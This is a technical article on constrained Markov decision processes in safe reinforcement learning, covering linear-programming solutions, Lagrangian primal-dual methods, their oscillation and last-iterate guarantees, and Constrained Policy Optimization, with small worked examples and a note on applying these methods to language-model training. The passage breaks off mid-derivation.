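# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning and language-model training

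## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which an agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping one or more separately counted costs within fixed limits. Operations researchers developed the model for problems such as road maintenance, and it later became the usual way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers now apply it to simulated and real robots and to the training of language models, where the reward represents helpful answers and the cost represents harmful ones.

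### States, actions and rewards

A constrained Markov decision process extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions it can take. A transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each step also yields a number called the reward. A distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. For a robot arm in a factory, the state might be the angles of the joints and the positions of the parts, the action might be a command to the motors, and the reward might be one point for each finished product.

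A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A stationary policy may choose actions at random, but the probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time or the history.

Rewards arrive over many steps, so the model needs a way to add them up. The common choice is to discount: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and one point per step forever adds up to 100 rather than to infinity. The total still varies from run to run, because both the world and the policy can be random. The agent's aim is therefore the expected return, the average of the discounted total over all the runs that the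 policy could produce:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

### Costs and limits

A CMDP adds cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_m$, which assign numbers to steps just as the reward does, and a limit $d_i$ for each of them. The expected discounted cost $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ has the same form as $J(\pi)$, with $c_i$ in place of $r$. In the formulation that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought into deep reinforcement learning, the problem is

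$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m.$$

A policy that meets every limit is feasible. The best policy is the feasible one with the highest expected return.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost of accidents separate instead of subtracting it from the reward. Achiam and colleagues argue that, for a machine that works near people, it can be easier to specify a reward and a constraint than to get the right behaviour from the reward alone. If everything is combined into one number, the designer has to decide how many finished products are worth one blow to a worker. Setting a limit still requires an unpleasant decision about how many blows are tolerable on average, but the answer does not change when the price of the product does.

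A very small example shows what the limit does to the solution. An agent makes a single decision and then the episode ends. The fast action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The slow action earns 0.2 and costs nothing. The limit on expected cost is 0.25. If the agent takes the fast action with probability $p$, then

$$J = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p, \qquad J_c = p \le 0.25.$$

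Reward rises with $p$, so the best choice is $p = 0.25$, which gives an expected reward of 0.40. Always acting fast would earn 1 but cost four times the limit. Always acting slowly is feasible but earns only 0.2, half as much as the random policy. Under the random policy, no single decision costs 0.25, since three quarters of decisions cost nothing and the rest cost four times the limit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Blackwell's classical 1965 result that in an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, some deterministic policy is optimal, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state. Adding a cost limit removes both guarantees. The fast/slow problem shows that the first can fail. Subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed weight (a Lagrange multiplier) does not solve this problem, because it produces another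 ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic policy among its optimal ones.

A policy that satisfies a limit on an expected value for one mix of starting states may violate it for another. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns 1 under the main reward but −1 under a second reward, whose expected value must not fall below zero. Staying on the left earns nothing under either, and staying on the right earns 1 under both. Only the first step counts. The second reward earned in episodes that start on the right can therefore offset losses in episodes that start on the left. If 75% of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. If all episodes start on the left, it must always stay there. Using the policy computed for the 75% mix when every episode starts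 on the left would give an expected second reward of −1/3, which is below the limit.

### Solving a small problem exactly

Work on such problems is much older than deep learning. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimising a long-run average cost under linear conditions on how often each state and action occurs. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) described a large application, planning maintenance for Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network. A Markov model described how traffic and weather wear out a road and how repairs improve it. Linear programming then found the cheapest way to keep the network at specified standards, as the later review *20/30 Hindsight* explains. The system saved 14 million dollars in its first year, almost a third of the state's budget for road preservation.

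The standard reference for the theory is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and the safe reinforcement learning literature takes its definitions from there. The central step is a change of variables. Instead of searching over policies, one searches over how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The discounted visit frequency is

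$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\big].$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes these numbers add up to 1. Expected return is now a weighted sum, $(1-\gamma)J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and expected cost has the same form. The whole problem becomes a linear programme, meaning that the objective and all the conditions are linear in the unknowns:

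$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\ & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_i \quad \text{for every } i,\\
& \sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line requires the visits to each state to equal the episodes that start there plus the transitions into it. Any $x$ that satisfies this constraint belongs to the stationary policy $\pi(a|s) = x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$, with an arbitrary choice of action in states that the agent never visits. The agent therefore never needs to remember its past in a CMDP of this kind. In the fast/slow problem, the programme reduces to two unknowns that sum to 1, and the fast one can be at most 0.25.

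The scaling of the limit is easy to omit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the programme with $d_i$ where it should have $(1-\gamma)d_i$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this error would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

The linear programme also shows why an optimal policy may need randomness. The possible visit frequencies form a solid with flat faces. For long-run averages, and under a condition on how the states connect, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the solid's corners are exactly the deterministic policies. A linear programme that has a solution has one at a corner, so without a cost limit some deterministic policy is optimal. A cost limit cuts the solid and creates new corners, which generally lie between old ones and so correspond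 to randomised policies. In the fast/slow problem, the solid is a line from "always slow" to "always fast", and the limit cuts it a quarter of the way along.

The agent needs little randomness, though. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved that with $K$ limits on long-run average costs, the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. With one limit, an agent with ten thousand states therefore needs to randomise in at most one of them. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved a similar bound for discounted problems: with $M$ limits, the agent needs at most $M$ actions beyond those of a deterministic policy. Ross also showed that with a single limit on a long-run average, a fixed rotation of actions is optimal too, so the agent doesn't need to randomise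 at all. For example, an agent that repeatedly faces the fast/slow choice can act fast every fourth time.

Engineers might well want to avoid random policies. Szepesvári points out that random decisions are hard to defend in a self-driving car, where people will ask who is accountable and why the car did what it did. But insisting on a deterministic stationary policy makes the problem harder to solve, in addition to losing reward. Checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large problem, whereas the same check over random policies is a linear programme.

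### From tables to neural networks

Linear programming requires all the transition probabilities and one unknown for every pair of state and action. A robot with a camera has more possible states than any computer could list, and usually nobody can write down the probabilities. Reinforcement learning works from samples instead. The program runs its current policy, typically a neural network, records the rewards and costs, estimates $J$ and $J_c$ from these records, and adjusts the policy. The definition of the problem stays the same, but the optimality proof no longer applies. The algorithm uses estimates in place of the linear programme's exact sums, and half-trained policies act in the world during learning.

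Language models entered this field through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy is the language model, the state is a user's prompt and the action is the answer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise this score minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this among the emerging uses of safe reinforcement learning, because developers want to prevent harmful or biased text without losing helpfulness. The constrained version adds a cost for harm, which another learned model supplies. If one treats a whole answer as one action,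 this problem has the same form as the fast/slow problem, with one decision per episode and a limit on the average cost.

### What a guarantee covers

"The policy satisfies the constraint" can mean many things, depending first on which quantity the limit applies to. Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations, which reduce to five if we ignore variants that differ only in how they define the cost or whether the limit changes over time.

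| What the limit applies to | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big] \le d$ |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ |
| Probability that an episode ever reaches an unsafe state (a chance constraint) | $\Pr_\pi(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \delta$ |
| Total cost of every episode | $\Pr_\pi\big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\big) = 1$ |
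| Cost at every step of every episode | $\Pr_\pi(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ for every $t$ |

The top row is the standard form of the CMDP, the expected-cost constraint, which is also the most popular in practice. It limits only the average cost. Suppose the agent faces the fast/slow choice ten times in a row and acts fast with probability 0.25 each time. Its average cost per decision is exactly at the limit, but 94% of such runs contain at least one fast action. The constraint also allows rare, severe costs, since a cost of 250 that occurs once in a thousand episodes also averages 0.25. If the cost of every decision had to stay at or below 0.25, only the slow action would remain, and the reward would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. Wachi and colleagues make the general point that formulations that must hold with certainty are usually safer but usually earn less reward.

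For some hazards, only the bottom row is appropriate. Kushwaha and colleagues list the torque on a robot's joints, the dose in radiation therapy and the pressure in a chemical plant, where exceeding the limit once can do permanent damage. Engineers often enforce such limits with a separate mechanism that blocks or corrects unsafe actions, rather than through the learning itself.

The constraints in different rows are related. The expected number of visits to unsafe states is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit, so a limit of 0.05 on the expected number also keeps the share of unsafe episodes at or below 5%. The reverse does not hold, and discounting weakens the guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a failure, so the discounted cost can look acceptable while the true failure rate is well over the limit. A limit on each episode's total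 cost can also be turned into a limit on each step if the agent tracks its remaining budget, which starts at $d$. After every step, the agent subtracts the cost and divides the result by $\gamma$, and the next step is acceptable as long as its cost fits within what is left.

When a safety guarantee applies matters as much as which quantity it limits. A proof may cover every policy produced during training, which matters when a physical robot learns around people. Or it may cover only the policy to which training converges, which can be enough when all the learning happens in a simulator. Wachi and colleagues list 18 published algorithms for expected-cost limits with live interaction. One has a safety guarantee both during training and after convergence, five have one only after convergence, and twelve have neither. The twelve include some of the most widely used methods in the field.

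A proof of convergence may not apply to the policy that people deploy. A training run on the fast/slow problem could swing back and forth, with "always fast" as the current policy a quarter of the time and "always slow" the rest. Averaged over the run, cost would be 0.25 and reward 0.40, both exactly optimal. A mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from the run at random and follows it, would have the same expected cost and reward. But developers normally keep the last iterate, the policy that exists when training stops. In this run, it has a one in four chance of being "always fast", which breaks the limit every time.

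The proof's linear programme assumes that the exact transition probabilities are known. Learning algorithms replace that assumption with others, for instance that the cost estimates are accurate enough. Nearly all of them take the cost function as given. That is reasonable when the cost is a count of collisions in a simulator, but much less so when it is a network's prediction of what people would find harmful, because limiting the predicted harm does not guarantee a limit on the actual harm. As the two-state example shows, the proof also takes the distribution of starting states as known, which for a language model means the distribution of prompts.

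Some guarantees also depend on the initial policy. The theoretical update from which Achiam and colleagues derive their algorithm keeps every later policy within the limits, provided that the initial policy was within them. A robot can often meet that condition by standing still. A language model that exceeds its harm limit before constrained training starts does not meet it, so the algorithm has to reach a policy that satisfies the constraints before the guarantee applies.

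## How the Lagrangian method works and what its proofs promise

Most algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning replace the limit on cost with a penalty. They subtract λ from the reward for each unit of cost, and adjust λ during training to find the value at which the average cost meets the limit. For any fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so existing reinforcement learning software can do most of the computation.

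### From a limit to a price

With a single cost, the Lagrangian of the problem is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose one fixes the policy and then picks the λ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 gives the smallest value, which is $J(\pi)$. If the policy is over the limit, a larger λ always makes $L$ smaller, and there is no floor. Choosing the policy first and λ second is therefore the original constrained problem in disguise, because any policy over the limit scores minus infinity.

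The Lagrangian method reverses the order. It fixes λ and looks for the policy that maximises $L$. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so this is an ordinary MDP with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The result is the dual function

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

$D(\lambda)$ is never smaller than the constrained optimum, since the best feasible policy already gives $L$ at least that value. The dual problem is to find the minimum of $D$, which is the tightest such bound. $D$ is convex because it is the maximum of many straight lines in λ, one for each policy. Any local minimum of $D$ is therefore a global minimum, however complicated the policies are.

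The slope of $D$ at λ is $d - J_c(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy for that λ. To go downhill, the algorithm moves λ the opposite way:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Here η is a step size. In each round of training, the agent runs its policy and records rewards and costs separately. A standard algorithm improves the policy for the combined reward $r - \lambda_k c$. The program then estimates the policy's average cost and applies the formula, which raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier.

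In dual descent, the policy step runs until the policy is nearly optimal for the current λ. A primal-dual method updates the policy only once or a few times before changing λ again, which takes much less computation. Both methods adjust the weight during training, whereas a fixed penalty requires someone to guess it. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that guessing the weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links a weight to the cost of the policy it produces.

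### Why there is no duality gap

Reversing the order is harmless only if the lowest value of $D$ equals the constrained optimum. The difference between them is the duality gap. Convex problems have no gap under mild conditions, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for pressing a button twice in a row and nothing otherwise. It earns 1 if it always presses and 0 if it never does. The policy halfway between these, which presses with probability 1/2 each time, earns 1/4 on average, which is less than 1/2, the average of the two returns.

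Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is still zero. Their argument uses the visit frequencies from the linear programme. The average of two sets of visit frequencies always belongs to some policy, though not to the one halfway between the original two. In the button problem, it belongs to a policy that presses the first time with probability 1/2 and, having pressed once, always presses again. That policy earns exactly 1/2. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the visit frequencies, so for any two policies there is a third whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, meaning that each equal relaxation of the limit adds no more reward than the one before. A standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the gap is zero. For problems with finitely many states and actions, this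 also follows from the duality of linear programmes, but their proof covers continuous problems as well.

The fast/slow problem confirms this. If $p$ is the probability of acting fast, the Lagrangian is $0.2 + 0.8p - \lambda(p - 0.25)$. When λ is below 0.8, the Lagrangian is largest at $p = 1$, so $D = 1 - 0.75\lambda$. When λ is above 0.8, it is largest at $p = 0$, so $D = 0.2 + 0.25\lambda$. The two lines meet at λ = 0.8, where $D$ reaches its minimum of 0.40, which equals the best feasible reward.

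The theorem requires bounded rewards and a strictly feasible policy, one that keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). If some policy earns $\bar J$ and stays below the limit by a margin ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most $(J^* - \bar J)/\xi$, where $J^*$ is the constrained optimum. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use this bound to restrict λ to an interval. In the fast/slow problem, the constrained optimum is 0.4 and "always slow" earns 0.2 with a margin of 0.25, so the bound is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.25 = 0.8, which equals the optimal multiplier. A smaller margin can allow a much larger multiplier. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising throughout training.

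For neural networks the result is only approximate, because a network of a given size cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for any policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ε of it, measured by the total difference in action probabilities in the state where the two differ most. The error in the dual value is then proportional to ε, but the constant multiplying ε can be large in long tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, after which it earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, a perfect policy earns 100, while a network that cannot reduce the probability of the wrong action below 0.05% earns at most 95.3, a loss of at least 4.7. Under the printed theorem, the loss here could be at most 0.1, because the bound divides ε by $1-\gamma$ once. Deriving a bound on returns from the paper's own lemma on visit frequencies requires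 dividing twice.

A small experiment shows how a coarse policy affects the duality gap. An agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shortest route used the unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the researchers computed the best path for each λ exactly, the gap vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step per λ, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. They then forced neighbouring cells of the map to share one action rule. The gap widened as the groups of cells grew, and with very large groups the agent could not learn the task.

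Paternain and colleagues admit that most networks in use do not satisfy their assumption. For continuous actions, the network usually outputs the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A car with such a policy cannot choose at random between swerving left and swerving right without sometimes driving straight ahead. Their convergence theorem also assumes that every policy step lands within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current λ, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

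The absence of a gap also depends on having one fixed transition rule. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies limits that must hold for the worst transition rule in some range, such as for a robot whose parts wear out. In its example, the agent earns 1 per step at home but must also spend some time at a second place, from which it always returns home after one step. The action that takes it there works with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the reward is that the action works often, while the worst case for the requirement is that it rarely works. Because these cases come from different transition rules, there is no common set of visit frequencies to average. With γ = 0.5 and a requirement of 0.1 discounted steps away, the best policy has a worst-case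 return of 1.727, while the lowest value of $D$ is 1.755. As Ma and colleagues note, such a gap does not prove that a primal-dual method must fail, but it removes the usual argument that it will succeed.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

A zero gap means that the dual problem has the right value, but solving it does not necessarily give the right policy. At λ = 0.8, the Lagrangian of the fast/slow problem is 0.40 for every $p$, so the combined reward does not favour the correct mix, $p = 0.25$, over "always fast", "always slow" or any other mix. At any other λ, the only best reply is either "always fast" or "always slow".

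Dual descent therefore cannot settle. Suppose that λ has reached 0.79 and that η = 0.1:

| Update | λ | Best reply | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.790 | always fast | 1 | +0.075 |
| 2 | 0.865 | always slow | 0 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.840 | always slow | 0 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0.815 | always slow | 0 | −0.025 |
| 5 | 0.790 | always fast | 1 | +0.075 |

The cycle repeats forever. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.8, but the policy still jumps between the extremes. Moving both $p$ and λ by small gradient steps doesn't help either, because $p$ increases while λ is below 0.8 and λ increases while $p$ is above 0.25, so the pair circles around the solution. Simultaneous updates multiply the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ each round until the path hits a boundary.

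*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural example. All four of its researchers had also worked on the proof of the zero-gap theorem. An agent has to watch two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and has a base, $R_0$. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise be at the base as much as possible. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step, which gives each place exactly a third of the time.

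The Lagrangian turns this into an ordinary problem with a reward of 1 per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at $R_2$. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy is to be at the base every other step, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ together get only half the time instead of the required two thirds. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the best policy is to stay at $R_1$ forever, and the same goes for $\lambda_2$ and $R_2$. If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, and finding the one that solves the original problem is as hard as solving that problem directly.

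Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be common. Whenever the solution of a CMDP has to be random, some deterministic policy achieves the same Lagrangian value at the correct multiplier, so knowing the multiplier isn't enough to identify the optimal policy. They conclude that dual methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy.

### Using the average

The averages over the cycle in the table are nevertheless exactly optimal. For the cost there is a short proof, and it works for any CMDP. Every update adds at least $\eta(J_c(\pi_k) - d)$ to λ. Summing over $T$ updates gives

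$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \ \le\ \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as training goes on, so the average excess must too, even if individual policies still exceed the limit.

This is why the classical guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture policy. After enough updates, a policy drawn at random from the whole run has an expected reward within ε of the optimum and an expected cost at most ε over the limit, averaged over the random draw. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, argue that this is impractical because every policy from the run must be stored and the guarantee doesn't cover the individual policy drawn. Redrawing before every episode keeps the average correct over many episodes, but some episodes will follow a policy far over the limit.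 If a manufacturer instead draws once for each robot, a quarter of the robots in the fast/slow problem will always act fast.

With a small table of states, the stored policies can be merged into one by averaging their visit frequencies and converting the result back into action probabilities. This method does not work for neural networks, and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe finding a compact network for the average policy as a difficult problem in itself.

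Their remedy is to keep updating λ after training. The policy receives the current multipliers as input along with the state, and learns the best behavior for every value they might take. During training, the multipliers are drawn at random. In deployment, the agent measures its costs over a short period, updates λ by the usual formula and acts on the new value. Each multiplier therefore records how far the agent has fallen behind on the corresponding requirement. When the agent has spent too little time at $R_1$, $\lambda_1$ rises above 1 and the policy directs the agent there.

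The researchers proved that, given a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and unbiased cost measurements, the long-run average satisfies every limit with probability one. The average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far a single step can be from its target. In the three-state problem, the learned policy kept switching between leaving $R_1$ at once and staying there, and the time average was a third. Another test used a square area with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

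In the fast/slow problem, the same device would make the agent act fast on every fourth decision, so the number of fast actions in 1,000 decisions would always be within one of 250. Under a random policy with $p = 0.25$, that number would have a standard deviation of about 14.

However, the agent must be able to measure the cost while it works, and the limit holds only over its history as a whole. A chatbot would have to score each answer for harm and adjust its caution according to the scores of its answers to earlier users. One could instead leave an ordinary primal-dual method running, without training the policy on many multipliers in advance, but then the policy has to relearn its behaviour at each switch. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues did this on the three-state problem, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. In between,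 the multiplier overshot and the violation grew.

### Guarantees for the last iterate

Most theorems about the last iterate start by making the best reply unique. Entropy regularisation does so by adding a bonus, with weight τ, for spreading probability over several actions. In the fast/slow problem, the best reply then becomes

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 0.8)/\tau}}.$$

The best reply now changes smoothly around λ = 0.8 instead of jumping. With τ = 0.1, the correct mix $p = 0.25$ is the only best reply at λ = 0.91. Starting again from λ = 0.79 with η = 0.1, the first reply is 0.52 instead of 1, and λ climbs steadily to 0.91 and stays there. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same smoothing effect and also makes closed-form solutions possible for language models.

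The bonus also makes the agent vary its actions even where one is plainly best, so an accurate solution needs a small τ. But a small τ makes the slope steep again. With τ = 0.001 and the same step size, the oscillation returns, and λ has to move in much smaller steps. This conflict between accuracy and step size is the main reason last-iterate methods need so many updates.

Ding and colleagues combined the entropy bonus with a term that pulls λ towards zero. They proved that the last policy is within ε of the optimum in both reward and cost after a number of updates that grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, up to logarithmic factors. They also analysed an "optimistic" method that needs no entropy bonus. It makes a trial step, measures the gradients there, then uses them to take the real step from the original point, which damps the circling. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but that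 factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. The proof also requires that every state can be a starting state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often.

In their experiment, a plain primal-dual method was still oscillating when training ended, and its final policy broke the limit. The final policies of both new methods stayed within it. A third approach, using a PID controller to steady λ, hardly oscillated but earned far less reward. Ding and colleagues point out that an average or a mixture can completely hide such oscillations.

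The most recent results come from Lu and colleagues, who also use an entropy bonus and a pull on λ. After the last update of λ, their algorithm holds λ fixed and trains the policy a little longer to get the one to deploy. They count the policy-gradient evaluations needed for an error of order ε. The right-hand column below gives these counts for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, which can be large in practice.

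| Method | Growth | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, policy almost fully trained for each λ | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 10 thousand |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per λ, well-prepared start | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 10 million |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per λ, any start | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 10 billion |
| Ding and colleagues, entropy method | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 1 trillion |

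The well-prepared start, which trains the policy almost to the optimum for the initial λ before λ changes, takes little computation. After that, each change in λ shifts the optimum so little that a single policy update is enough to keep the policy close to it. Lu and colleagues describe $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ as the fastest known last-iterate rate for primal-dual methods that do not require every state to be a possible starting state.

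They still require a strictly feasible policy, and their theorems cover only tabular and log-linear policies. A tabular policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state. A log-linear policy computes the probabilities from a fixed list of features, and learning changes only the weights on those features. For the log-linear case, the features must also make it possible to predict future reward and cost with an error of order $\epsilon^4$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is one part in a hundred million, again ignoring constants. A deep network learns its features as well as its weights, so the theorems don't cover it. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation and large control tasks to future work.

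Their experiments are correspondingly small. One closely resembles the fast/slow problem. It has two actions, and the agent may choose the rewarding one at most 30% of the time. A standard primal-dual method oscillated over 1,000 updates, while theirs converged to the correct mix of actions. The other two experiments are grid worlds with 21 and 25 states, and their method again converged without oscillation. Both grid worlds started the agent in a uniformly random state, so the tests did not cover the harder case that the new theory adds.

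### Zero violation and its price

"Within ε" allows the final policy to be slightly over the limit, and the pull on λ can itself cause this. With its weight and τ both at 0.01, the fast/slow problem settles at $p = 0.258$ instead of 0.25. Training against a stricter limit can correct this. Aiming for 0.24 gives a final $p$ of about 0.248, and the reward falls from 0.400 to 0.398. Ding and colleagues proved that for a small enough ε, some tightening of this kind always brings the last iterate within the real limit while keeping the reward within ε of the optimum.

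Bai, Bedi and colleagues worked out how much tightening a learning algorithm needs when it does not know the transition probabilities, in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021). Tightening by κ lowers the optimal reward by at most κ/φ, where φ is the margin of a strictly feasible policy. The number of samples their algorithm needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, the same rate as without tightening. The best earlier method with zero violation needed $1/\epsilon^5$.

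The guarantee requires the designer to know φ, which the algorithm uses to set the range of the multipliers. The algorithm also needs a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action, including dangerous ones. The output policy is rebuilt from averaged visit frequencies, which requires a table. Bai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a queue with room for five customers, over 200 runs. With the stricter limits, the average constraint values ended clearly on the safe side, and the reward was almost the same.

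Their theorem guarantees that the final policy satisfies the limits in expectation over the randomness of training, but it does not cover the policies along the way. Other "zero violation" results, which Ding and colleagues distinguish from their own, do cover the training period, but they add up the excess over all episodes, so cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. By that measure, the cycle in the table above has no violation, although one policy in four reaches four times the limit.

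Keeping every policy within the limit during learning is a much stronger requirement. Constrained Policy Optimization tries to meet it by enforcing the limit at every update. The agent has to start from a policy known to be safe, and its uncertainty about the costs limits how fast it can move away from that policy.

Suppose the designer of the fast/slow agent knows that acting slowly costs nothing and that acting fast costs at most 1. The true average cost of acting fast is 0.5, so the best policy acts fast half the time and earns 0.60. At the start, the agent must plan for a cost of 1, so it can act fast at most a quarter of the time and earns 0.40. Once it has seen enough fast actions to be confident that their average cost is below 0.625, it can act fast 40% of the time and earn 0.52. It gives up reward in the meantime to stay within the limit. If the designer did not know that acting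 slowly is safe, the agent would have no safe way to begin.

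## Constrained Policy Optimization: a limit enforced at every update

Achiam and colleagues presented Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 as the first policy-search method to guarantee that the cost stays within the limit throughout training for any type of policy, including neural networks. CPO estimates a new policy's cost before the agent runs it and considers only policies whose estimated cost is within the limit, so the guarantee depends on how wrong that estimate can be.

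### Estimating the cost of a policy nobody has run

Suppose the agent has run its current policy $\pi_k$ and recorded the costs. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra discounted cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then goes back to $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ all along. For any other policy $\pi$, an exact identity holds:

$$J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big],$$

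where $x_\pi$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ visits each state. The trouble is that nobody knows $x_\pi$ until the agent has run $\pi$. CPO uses the recorded states instead, replacing $x_\pi$ with $x_{\pi_k}$. The result is the surrogate cost.

Suppose that pressing the button from the previous section twice in a row now incurs a cost of 1, and ignore discounting. The current policy presses with probability 0.1 each time, so its expected cost is 0.01. A new policy would press with probability 0.3. The surrogate estimate of its cost is 0.05, but the true cost is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The estimate is too low because it uses episodes recorded under the current policy. The agent makes the first press, after which a second would incur the cost, in only 10% of those episodes, but would do so in 30% under the new policy. The error is much smaller when the policy changes less. If the new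 probability is 0.145, the surrogate estimate is 0.019 and the true cost is 0.021.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on this error. They measured the change in policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of action probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Going from 0.1 to 0.145 is a divergence of about 0.01. If $\bar D(\pi,\pi_k)$ is the average divergence over the recorded states, then

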